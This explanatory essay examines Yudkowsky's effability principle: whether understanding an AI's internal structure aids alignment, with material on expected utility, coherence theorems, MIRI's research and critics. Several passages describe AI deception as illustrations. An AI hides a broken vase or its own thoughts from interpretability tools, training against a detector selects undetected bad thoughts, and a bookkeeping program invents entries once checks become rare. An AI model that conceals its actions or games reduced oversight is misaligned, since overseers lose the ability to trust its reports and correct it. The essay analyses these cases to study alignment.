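# The effability principle: whether AI is safer when its designers can say how it thinks

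## What does the effability principle say?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the effability principle as a way to make artificial intelligence safe. He set it out on a short wiki page that he last edited on 17 February 2017. As worded in LessWrong's *Effability principle*, it says that the more insight designers have into "the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations", the better their chances of aligning that AI. Arbital's *Understandability principle* has a one-line version, which ties the designers' safety to how well they understand "the inner structure of how your AI thinks". "Effable", the rare opposite of "ineffable", means able to be put into words.

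Yudkowsky wrote the page for Arbital, a website that its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, according to the team's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

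Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* reserves the word "principle" for a broad design goal that has already informed more than one specific proposal and that more than one person thinks is good. The non-adversarial principle qualified. It holds that designers should never build a computation that looks for ways to hurt them and then try to stop it, and it had informed work on suspend buttons that an AI would have no reason to disable. Authors could post newer ideas as "proposed principles", and Yudkowsky gave effability that label.

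### Why designers might not know what they have built

Arbital defines alignment as the challenge of building AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. That emphasis matters here because anyone can observe behaviour, while goals and values have to be inferred or found inside the machine. An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down. LessWrong's *Corrigibility* goes beyond obedience and calls for an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers, rather than one that wants to deceive them but can't.

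A programmer can usually point to the lines that do a given job in a program written by hand. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody wrote specific lines of code for most of what they can do. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting these weights when the network makes mistakes.

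The usual way to adjust the weights is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces error. For example, a network might have a single weight, *w*, that multiplies its input. If the input and the right answer are both 2 and *w* starts at 0.8, the network outputs 1.6 and its squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error at that point is −1.6, so a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 0.88 and the error drops to about 0.058. Training a large model repeats this step over an enormous number of examples, adjusting billions of weights at once.

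A designer can understand every part of that procedure and still not know what it has produced. Nothing in it mentions edges, faces, grammar or goals, yet the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges, and deeper layers faces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call modern AIs "grown, not crafted" in *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

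The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input, for each input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out, and Anthropic's researchers concede that they cannot easily decode them. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

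### The broad claim and the narrow one

Few people who worry about alignment would deny the understandability principle, which is that it helps to know "what the heck is going on inside your AI." LessWrong's *Understandability principle*, written by Arbital's contributors, says that, taken broadly, the principle may verge on an applause light. LessWrong's *Applause Light* defines that as an empty statement that produces good feeling and no new information. The term comes from the sign that tells a studio audience when to clap.

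The only people the contributors knew of who argued against the broad principle rejected one of two theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. The second is that a future worth having, even by very broad-minded standards, will not come about unless somebody aims for it. Anyone who rejects either thesis has little reason to think that alignment takes deliberate effort, and so little reason to care whether the designers understand the machine.

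The same page calls effability a "more controversial subthesis". It concerns a particular kind of understanding, in which a designer can describe how the smaller pieces of an AI's thought relate to one another. Suppose a researcher finds that one group of activations rises whenever a model reads French. This counts towards understandability, because it is knowledge of what is going on inside the model, but it adds little to effability. The researcher still doesn't know what the rest of the network does with the signal, how the model gets from what it believes to what it does, or whether "what it believes" corresponds to a separate part of the machine at all. Someone can therefore accept the understandability principle but doubt the effability principle because they think the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Yudkowsky named one such rival, the supervisability principle, which puts the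 effort into making the AI's behaviour match human behaviour as faithfully as possible.

### How much Yudkowsky claimed in 2017

On LessWrong's effability page, Yudkowsky wrote that the principle "states (or rather hopes)" that marginally more insight into how an AI thinks makes its designers marginally more likely to succeed. He did not say that designers must be able to explain every part of an AI in plain words, or prove it safe, before they run it, though the name suggests a strong requirement and people often read it that way.

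The principle is that the more insight designers have into an AI's deep structure, the better their chance of aligning it. This could be true even if a well-understood AI would still probably go wrong. It also allows for success with very little insight. Yudkowsky described such a case, though he thought it a bad idea to try. He imagined someone using a large system trained by reward to carry out a drastic, world-changing act, with no idea where the system's preferences are stored or what they are. This person is so paranoid, installs so much monitoring and so many tripwires, and attempts so little that the plan works anyway.

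His one worked example of an insight is expected utility, the average score of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He warned that if other ideas of that importance remain undiscovered, the lack of them "may entirely doom" the alignment project, or at least make it far harder. He did not estimate how many such ideas there might be.

The principle's modesty makes it hard to use. Yudkowsky gave no measure of insight and no definition of "deep structure" beyond the example. The principle compares more insight with less but does not specify what designers should give up to get more, so a developer cannot use it to choose between an AI that is easier to understand and one that is easier to monitor.

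### Thinking in the operators' concepts

Five years later, Yudkowsky asked for something more definite in a list of corrigibility principles he wrote for *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, a co-written online novel. In June 2022, in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged other people to write a better list than the one he was drafting. According to *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*, the novel's background includes a world whose people have plans for a limited AI, to be built only in an emergency and with every safeguard they have been able to think of. Yudkowsky wrote the 2,169-word list in an afternoon. He had already written up some of the items more seriously elsewhere, but not others, so the list is best read as a set of design wishes from someone who had thought about them for years. It contains no experiments or proofs.

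One of the wishes is conceptual legibility, which means that the AI should, as far as possible, think in pieces that have "short descriptions in the mental language of its operators". The descriptions need only be reasonably short, because throughout the list, Yudkowsky was wary of pushing any quantity to its extreme. He wanted legibility at every level of the system's subtasks, so that an operator who inspected a subtask could work out what its internal state meant.

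That is a requirement on the machine's concepts, whereas effability concerns the designers' understanding of how the machine is put together, and a system can have either one without the other. Suppose a designer wrote the search procedure for a warehouse robot planner herself. The program starts with an empty plan, tries every available next step, scores the results, keeps the best fifty, and repeats this twenty times before it returns the winner. She knows where the options come from, that the scorer contains the preferences, and how much searching goes on. If she cuts the limit from twenty steps to five, she knows that the robots will commit to fewer steps at a time. But the steps come from a trained network, and each one is a list of 300 numbers that the robots' motors respond to. When the planner returns twenty such lists, she can explain exactly how it found them but has no idea what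 the robots are about to do.

Structural knowledge of this sort is still useful. *Constraining Minds, Not Goals* gives the example of a chess program. Someone who understands the program's search but cannot follow its evaluations can alter the search so that it never considers a move that sacrifices the queen. But this works because "sacrifices the queen" already has a meaning in the program's terms. The warehouse designer cannot bar her planner from blocking a fire exit until she knows which lists of numbers amount to blocking one.

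A second planner keeps its working notes in a vocabulary of 200 words that the operators chose, such as "pallet", "dock", "charge" and "blocked", and a trained network picks each word in turn. Anyone on the warehouse floor can read the notes, but nobody can say whether the network compares several routes before it picks, or repeats whatever was common in its training data, or where in it a preference for speed over care might sit. A strict reader of Yudkowsky's list would object that picking the words is thinking too, so the network should also be legible. By that standard, only the planner's notes pass.

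Yudkowsky treats the two difficulties as separate. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that he revised in 2025, he writes that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is thinking. One reason is that its matrices of numbers are opaque. The other is that whatever lies behind the numbers is "very likely, incredibly alien", and would not translate well into human thought even if researchers could see it. He gives this as his judgement and cites no measurement for it.

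### Why not let the AI explain itself?

An operator who cannot read an AI's plan could ask the AI to explain it. The 2022 list describes this as the alternative to conceptual legibility, and as obviously dangerous. If the plan is beyond human understanding, no explanation can convey it, but some explanations can still put the operators into the state that the AI has been built to count as "understanding". An AI with the goal of producing that state will look for those explanations.

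Suppose developers add an explaining module to the first warehouse planner and train it on operators' ratings of how well they understood its explanations. For one plan, the module could give an accurate explanation, with sixty pages of interactions between robots, or a false one, "the robots are going around a blocked aisle". The operators give the accurate explanation one point out of five and the false one five. Training on these ratings favours the false explanation, even if the module has no wish to deceive anybody, because the ratings didn't measure whether the explanation matched the plan.

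Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the general pattern in a reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, though he doubted that a long list of corrigibility principles was the right way to approach such problems. In one of his examples, an AI breaks a vase while cleaning a house. If it admits this, its owner rates it fairly well. A clumsy cover-up earns a worse rating, but a perfect one, with an identical vase and a consistent story, earns the best rating because the owner sees nothing wrong. In another example, people use interpretability tools to look at the AI's thoughts and then rate what they see. The ratings get worse as the AI goes from ignoring the tools, to trying to think in ways that look good, to trying to hide its thoughts and failing. If it hides them successfully, the ratings are excellent. MIRI's essay similarly warns that when developers train an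 AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that the detector misses. Readable concepts protect the operators from a persuasive explanation, but the protection weakens once developers start to reward the AI for how its thoughts read.

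## Why would knowing an AI's structure make it easier to align?

Yudkowsky argues for the effability principle mostly through the example of expected utility. On LessWrong's effability page, he compares a designer who knows the idea with one who has never heard of it. He admits the idea is so well known that it may no longer look like an insight. It helps a designer by dividing an agent into a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a probability distribution, which represents the agent's beliefs about what each action would lead to.

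The agent combines the two by working out the expected utility of every action open to it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

### New beliefs, same goal

Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that tries to grab some cheese and finds it is too high. Suppose the agent gives cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of 0, and can either jump or climb. At first it thinks jumping works with probability 0.8 and climbing with probability 0.3. The expected utility of jumping is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, against 0.3 for climbing, so it jumps. After several failures, it lowers its estimate for jumping to 0.1. Climbing still has an expected utility of 0.3, so now it climbs. Its behaviour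 and beliefs have changed, but its utilities are the same.

A change of goal would not have had this effect. If the failures had left the agent's beliefs unchanged and cut the utility of cheese from 1 to 0.1, jumping would score 0.08 and climbing 0.03, so the agent would keep jumping.

A designer who has never separated preferences from beliefs knows only that an agent has to change its behaviour when the world surprises it. As far as she can tell, everything inside the agent has to be open to change, including its goals. She would expect an AI with a fixed goal, such as getting cheese, to repeat the same failed jump forever, so she would dismiss stable goals as unworkable. According to Yudkowsky, people have made this argument many times. A designer who believes it has no reason to try to give an AI a good goal that lasts.

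She might also wrongly think that an AI needs a separate desire for every useful habit. Yudkowsky's counterexample is scientific curiosity. An agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would investigate the world because doing so helps it make paperclips, even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

His other example is chess, where a designer can specify a known, fixed preference for winning and let the AI's beliefs about which moves win become better than any human's. This is easier in chess than it would be for a powerful AI, because the rules define a win and a programmer can write the utility function in one line. Nobody has a comparable line for what people would want a powerful AI to do. Separating preferences from beliefs shows the designer which part of the agent to hold fixed, but she still has to work out what the preferences should be.

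### Would a capable AI have a utility function anyway?

Yudkowsky argues that a designer who doesn't intend to build in a utility function will probably get something like one anyway, and "you just won't know where it is". He thinks it's wiser to write the function in on purpose and know what it contains.

He based this prediction on coherence theorems. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines them as theorems under which an agent suffers some penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in some way. The usual illustration of a penalty is the money pump. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny for pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom.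 He now has the slice he started with and one penny less, and his preferences give him no reason to refuse the same trades again.

No set of utilities fits this diner's preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. With any consistent ranking of the toppings, he would have kept his penny. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses a similar cycle to argue that such preferences are irrational. Yudkowsky instead made a prediction about machines, that the more heavily something optimises an AI to avoid self-defeating behaviour, the more the AI will show some aspects of expected-utility reasoning.

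But in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky is explicit that the theorem covers outward behaviour, and this weakens the step from behaviour to structure. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If the administrator succeeds, his spending will be consistent with some price per life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his choices equally well. The theorem doesn't establish a dollar value in his head, and he may never have thought of any number at all. On the effability page, Yudkowsky also allowed that an advanced AI might only behave as though it had expected utility somewhere inside it. In that case, there may be no single place where the designer could find it.

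### Every behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic difficulty in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. An observer who knows what an agent would do after any possible history of the world can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent earns 1 at every step and would earn less by behaving any other way, so it maximises this function. The construction works for a chess champion and for a robot that only twitches. It also works for the pizza diner, who might have wanted most of all to pay a penny to go in a circle.

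Shah agreed that people shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent agent making exploitable mistakes. He denied that it must therefore be goal-directed, the property he thought dangerous, but left open the possibility that people would build goal-directed agents anyway. His argument especially weakens the advice to find the AI's utility function. The kind of function he constructed only lists everything the AI would do, so it wouldn't help a designer understand the AI.

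One reply is to accept the mathematics and compare descriptions by how short they are and how well they predict. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a utility function for the twitching robot is longer than a plain description of the twitching and predicts no better. A strong chess program, however, is better described by its goal. "It plays to win" is short, and it lets a beginner predict the result of a game without being able to predict a single move. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that the arguments matter. She defines goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

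A defender of Yudkowsky can also point to how developers train AI. If they score a delivery robot on parcels delivered, driving in circles lowers its score, so training will tend to remove any preference for circles. This is probably the best of the replies, but it changes the reason to expect something like a utility function. The reason is now that developers reward results, so the conclusion might not hold for a different training method.

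### Agents that leave some choices open

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite. He found none that proves an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or risk choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't involve self-defeating choices. The complete class theorem does involve them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a good part of what Yudkowsky needed to show.

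Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it might well not. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, and she prefers the egg with the dollar.

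An agent like this could be exploited. It starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. He proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The agent then avoids every money pump of this type without having a utility function. Thornley has also proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build an AI that lets people shut it down, which is one part of corrigibility.

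John Wentworth and David Lorell answered him in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they imagine ordering pizza together, each with a veto over any change of topping. Both like pepperoni one point better than mushroom. Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and Lorell ranks it above both, so Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can easily end up stuck with mushroom.

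Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before, the only effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. If that happens one time in ten, each gains 0.1 points on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to filling them in. They list several weaknesses in the argument, including that the two signers ignore future offers when they trade but plan ahead when they sign, and that both must hold the same beliefs about which offers will come.

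Thornley's agent avoids being exploited, but Wentworth and Lorell apply a higher standard, which is that the agent must miss no available gain. An AI under strong pressure to perform might well move towards that standard. However, their argument shows only that the AI would have an incentive to do so, and developers could train against that incentive.

### What language models choose and what moves them

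*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) later looked for utility functions in 23 language models by asking which they preferred in pairs drawn from a set of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". If the models had chosen at random, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would have formed a cycle like the pizza diner's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A fitted utility function also matched the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

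Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 rival statements. If a model's preferences are consistent, improving an outcome shouldn't make the model choose it less often over the same rival. Across 16 model set-ups, choices passed this test in 59.5% of cases on average, and the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, passed in 80.1%. When the same model saw two versions side by side, it picked the better one 98.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and the overall trend was usually in the right direction. Some dips may also be Thornley's gaps, where a model has no preference and picks arbitrarily.

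Even a well-fitting utility function may have little to do with what drives a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who couldn't see the offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

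A model might not believe the sponsor is real, but the prompts clearly had some effect. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain appeal for effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, and when the prize was something harmful, the work got worse. So a designer could use the fitted function to predict a model's answers to a questionnaire, but not to make the model work harder. This counts against the expectation that such models contain a utility function that someone could locate. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about AI far more heavily optimised than these models.

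The cheese example still holds despite all of this, because it doesn't depend on a theorem. It requires only that an agent can keep its goal while its beliefs change, and a designer who knows this has an option that the other designer doesn't. The concept has also shaped how researchers describe failures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique of this way of thinking, notes that researchers typically describe deceptive alignment as a mismatch between the utility function an AI has learned and the one people intended.

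Even Thornley's work is evidence for the effability principle. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants an AI *without* a stable utility function would need to know the coherence theorems they were trying to get around. Thornley arrived at his proposal for a shutdownable AI by working out exactly which axiom to drop. But expected utility is only one success, and it was picked in hindsight. MIRI researched the foundations of agency in the hope of finding more ideas like it.

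### Matching behaviour instead

Yudkowsky called the supervisability principle the "chief rival" to effability. Under this principle, developers match an AI's behaviour to people's. The case for it is that human behaviour is the one thing developers already know to be aligned, and they can train an AI's behaviour by comparing it directly with that of people, which they can't do with smaller pieces inside the machine. Both principles favour understanding the AI, but they differ over what designers should make easiest to understand.

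Judging an AI by its outputs has a real advantage over judging it by its structure. If an AI drafts a letter to a patient, a doctor can compare it with the letter she would have written. A researcher who finds a component that seems to govern caution has no component known to be good to compare it with. Developers can also train AI systems without first understanding how they work inside, and Paul Christiano's prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built by methods much like today's, starts from such systems.

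The weakness is that two systems with different goals can behave identically in every test. For example, one bookkeeping program might assign a utility of 1 to a correct entry, while another assigns 1 to any entry that the reviewer approves. The effort of working out a correct entry subtracts 0.1 from either program's utility, and the effort of inventing one subtracts 0.01. During testing the reviewer checks everything, so the second program's expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a correct entry and −0.01 for an invented one, and it gets every entry right, as the first program does.

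Once the programs are in use, the reviewer checks one entry in fifty and approves the rest without looking. An invented entry now has a 0.98 chance of approval, which makes it worth 0.97 to the second program, so that program starts inventing entries. The first program behaves as before. As in the cheese example, the second program's beliefs changed but its goal didn't. The tests had shown only the behavior that its goal and beliefs produced together, in conditions where both programs behaved the same way.

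A supporter of supervisability would answer that the reviewer should have tested the programs under realistic conditions, with some entries that appeared to go unchecked. That would expose the second program, as long as it couldn't tell a test from real work. A reviewer who knew the program's utilities could more simply calculate that it would no longer gain by inventing entries once she checked more than 9% of them, and then check one in ten.

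## Could a capable AI be built from parts its designers understand?

Long before neural networks dominated AI, Yudkowsky (2008) complained in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that users have no idea how a neural network reaches its decisions, and that such networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". He said the people who had spent decades improving them weren't thinking about long-term safety, and he didn't believe anyone could add safety to a finished design. He dreaded a field full of mature, powerful, public techniques that nobody could use to build a safe AI without "redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch".

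### MIRI looks for better foundations

MIRI tried to do some of that work in advance through its Agent Foundations agenda, whose general motive was the search for effability. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that designers of a machine smarter than themselves should know precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why it should solve it, rather than rely only on good test results and a gut feeling that it will keep working elsewhere. Researchers can't explain why a particular system works before it exists, but they could start defining the problem at once.

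Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence a foundation like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move doesn't. Shannon's 1950 account of ideal play refuted this. The player considers every move, every reply and every reply to that, as branches of a tree, and works back from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands this method knows what her shortcuts are approximating.

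One result was logical induction, an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements it hasn't had time to prove. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* describes each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, no trader who computes efficiently and can risk only a limited sum should be able to make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. This makes precise what people do informally when they call an unproved theorem "probably true". The work involved no practical engineering, as a MIRI board member remarked.

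Yudkowsky expected such research to be slow even with extra staff. On LessWrong's effability page, he worried that researchers would have to develop one deep idea after another, so he concluded that they should start early. He had made the same point in 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He argued there that unsafe AI, by contrast, could advance through many teams combining pieces and adding computing power, so slower growth might be good for safety. Commenters objected that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential. One added that safety research had so little money that it probably hadn't reached the point where extra staff would stop helping.

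Nate Soares (2018) described a more ambitious programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its staff looked for new methods of optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability", that could replace gradient descent. The new methods could be slower and harder to use than gradient descent, but they had to apply as broadly. Soares ruled out a return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write the rules of thought by hand. The staff tested their ideas by building software and kept the technical details private. Soares admitted that their algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

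By December 2020, Soares thought the project had "largely failed". He wrote in MIRI (2020) that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments. MIRI considered hosting a wider mix of approaches or committing to a new one. In 2023 it shifted towards policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

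Outsiders have little basis for choosing between Soares's explanations because MIRI kept the details private. Three years of work at an organisation that expected to spend about $7.4 million in total in 2020 is weak evidence that nobody can build such an AI. It is better evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about time, since AI trained by gradient descent advanced before the theory was ready.

### Where would the facts go?

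In 2016, Paul Christiano argued for planning around the possibility of "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10%, since learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. The builders of such an AI might learn nothing that made it easier to align. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning it was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that showing a problem is insoluble requires ruling out every possible solution. If they were right, he wanted to know early, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

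A stronger objection is that an understandable AI may have nowhere to store its knowledge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put this as a dilemma in 2025. Suppose an AI needs to know that tyres are usually black. If programmers write that into the source code, they also have to add that there are many kinds of tyre, that some aren't black and that a muddy one stops looking black, and then do the same for everything else in the world. Byrnes cites Cyc, a long project to write common sense down as logical rules, as a warning. He expects that a program complete enough to work would be too long for anyone to follow.

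If the AI learns about tyres instead, its learning algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the algorithm that produced GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or weights. Byrnes doubted that a different format would be easier to understand. A diagram of causes and effects with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would consist of entries such as "node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034". He also doubted that a drastically smaller model could hold enough knowledge. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word, even if it stored no facts about tyres.

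The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had gone further in 2023, arguing that a much more readable alternative to today's networks probably doesn't exist. Large networks of simple units are the only route to general intelligence that evolution or engineers have found. Of the versions known to be possible, matrices of digital weights look easiest to study, because researchers can copy them and read every number. In a system built from brain-like physical cells, measuring the strength of even one connection could take a lot of work. 1a3orn attributed the remaining difficulty to the subject matter. Any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent most of what people write about, so it would be hard to read whatever its components.

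The appeal to evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution never selected brains for being easy to understand. Engineers also mostly compete on performance, so neither search is much evidence of what a search for readable designs would find. One interpretability researcher who agreed with 1a3orn's conclusion still thought that neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their structure, since they represent concepts in overlapping and confusing ways.

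Older methods seem to offer an alternative. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who contrasted neural networks with decision trees and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables that influence one another's probabilities. But John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that such diagrams get their clarity from their labels. In his example, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. Replacing these labels with random strings would not change how a program using the diagram behaves, and the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and so the next day's productivity.

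Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the symbols inside a model to things outside it. On this view, checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is the same job as finding out what a neuron tracks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had earlier questioned the assumption that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A commenter on Wentworth's post agreed with him but thought the title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, though a model with a trillion may be as hopeless to understand as one with a quadrillion.

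Wentworth's argument is a stronger objection to conceptual legibility than to effability. Even if the labels in the pavement diagram are random strings, a designer still knows that the first variable can affect the last only through the one just before it. If she holds that middle variable fixed, changing the first will not affect the last. She knows how the variables relate without knowing that any of them represents rain.

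### Understanding the machinery but not the facts

One answer to Byrnes is therefore to accept that nobody will be able to read the facts an AI learns. It could learn a billion of them in a form its designers cannot interpret, provided they know how it forms beliefs, how it proposes actions and where its preferences are stored. Some AI systems that learn from reward already keep a model of the world separate from a function that scores outcomes. The designer knows which is which, even though each may be opaque.

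An AI's preferences have to refer to things in its model of the world. Suppose a designer wants an AI to produce diamond, which she defines as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the AI's model describes the world in terms of quantum physics, she has to find whatever in that model corresponds to a carbon atom before she can write the goal. Soares and Fallenstein had already listed this problem as open in 2014. Keeping the AI's preferences separate from its knowledge lets her ignore what it knows about unrelated things such as tyres, but she still has to understand what it knows about diamonds.

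Another reply borrows a rule from computer security, that people make a product secure by restricting how they build it, and seldom by securing it afterwards. A programmer who uses only loops that repeat a fixed number of times knows that her program will stop. It's much harder to be sure about a loop that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the loop passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that it always stops, a claim known as the Collatz conjecture. The hope is that some way of building AI would never produce the equivalent of that loop. But this requires a restriction that excludes the dangerous programs and still allows a capable AI, which is roughly what MIRI failed to find.

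Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence is understandable in principle. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), they recall that scientists once thought chemistry and physics could never account for life. They also argue that intelligence has regularities to discover, because much the same genes gave people brains that could chip handaxes and, later, design nuclear reactors. They cite Deep Blue, the chess computer, as a superhuman AI that people fully understand. Programmers wrote it by hand, so people can work out what each piece of its code does and how it fits with the rest.

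Deep Blue shows that a machine can outperform people at chess without being opaque. But it doesn't resolve Byrnes's dilemma, because its programmers could write down every rule of chess, the only world it dealt with. Soares observed in 2018 that this environment is much simpler than the real one. He and Yudkowsky also concede that a language model may have no short and complete description, since the machinery behind a single behaviour could be in a thousand places. They compare the model to a burning log, because people understand fire even though they can't predict which ember will float off first.

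Today's language models are a poor fit for the plan of understanding only the machinery, because they aren't designed with separate parts for beliefs and decisions. A single network handles both. Developers don't build in concepts such as "hypothesis" or "cause"; the model learns these along with everything else and represents them in the same tangled way. Nobody knows how to separate a model's decision-making and attach it to a different model of the world. This doesn't rule out an equally capable AI with separate parts, but Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of fully understood AI come only from narrow domains.

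### Does a powerful AI have to be complicated?

One commenter on Byrnes's dilemma traced MIRI's failure to a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Legg proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

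K(p) > n − c

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

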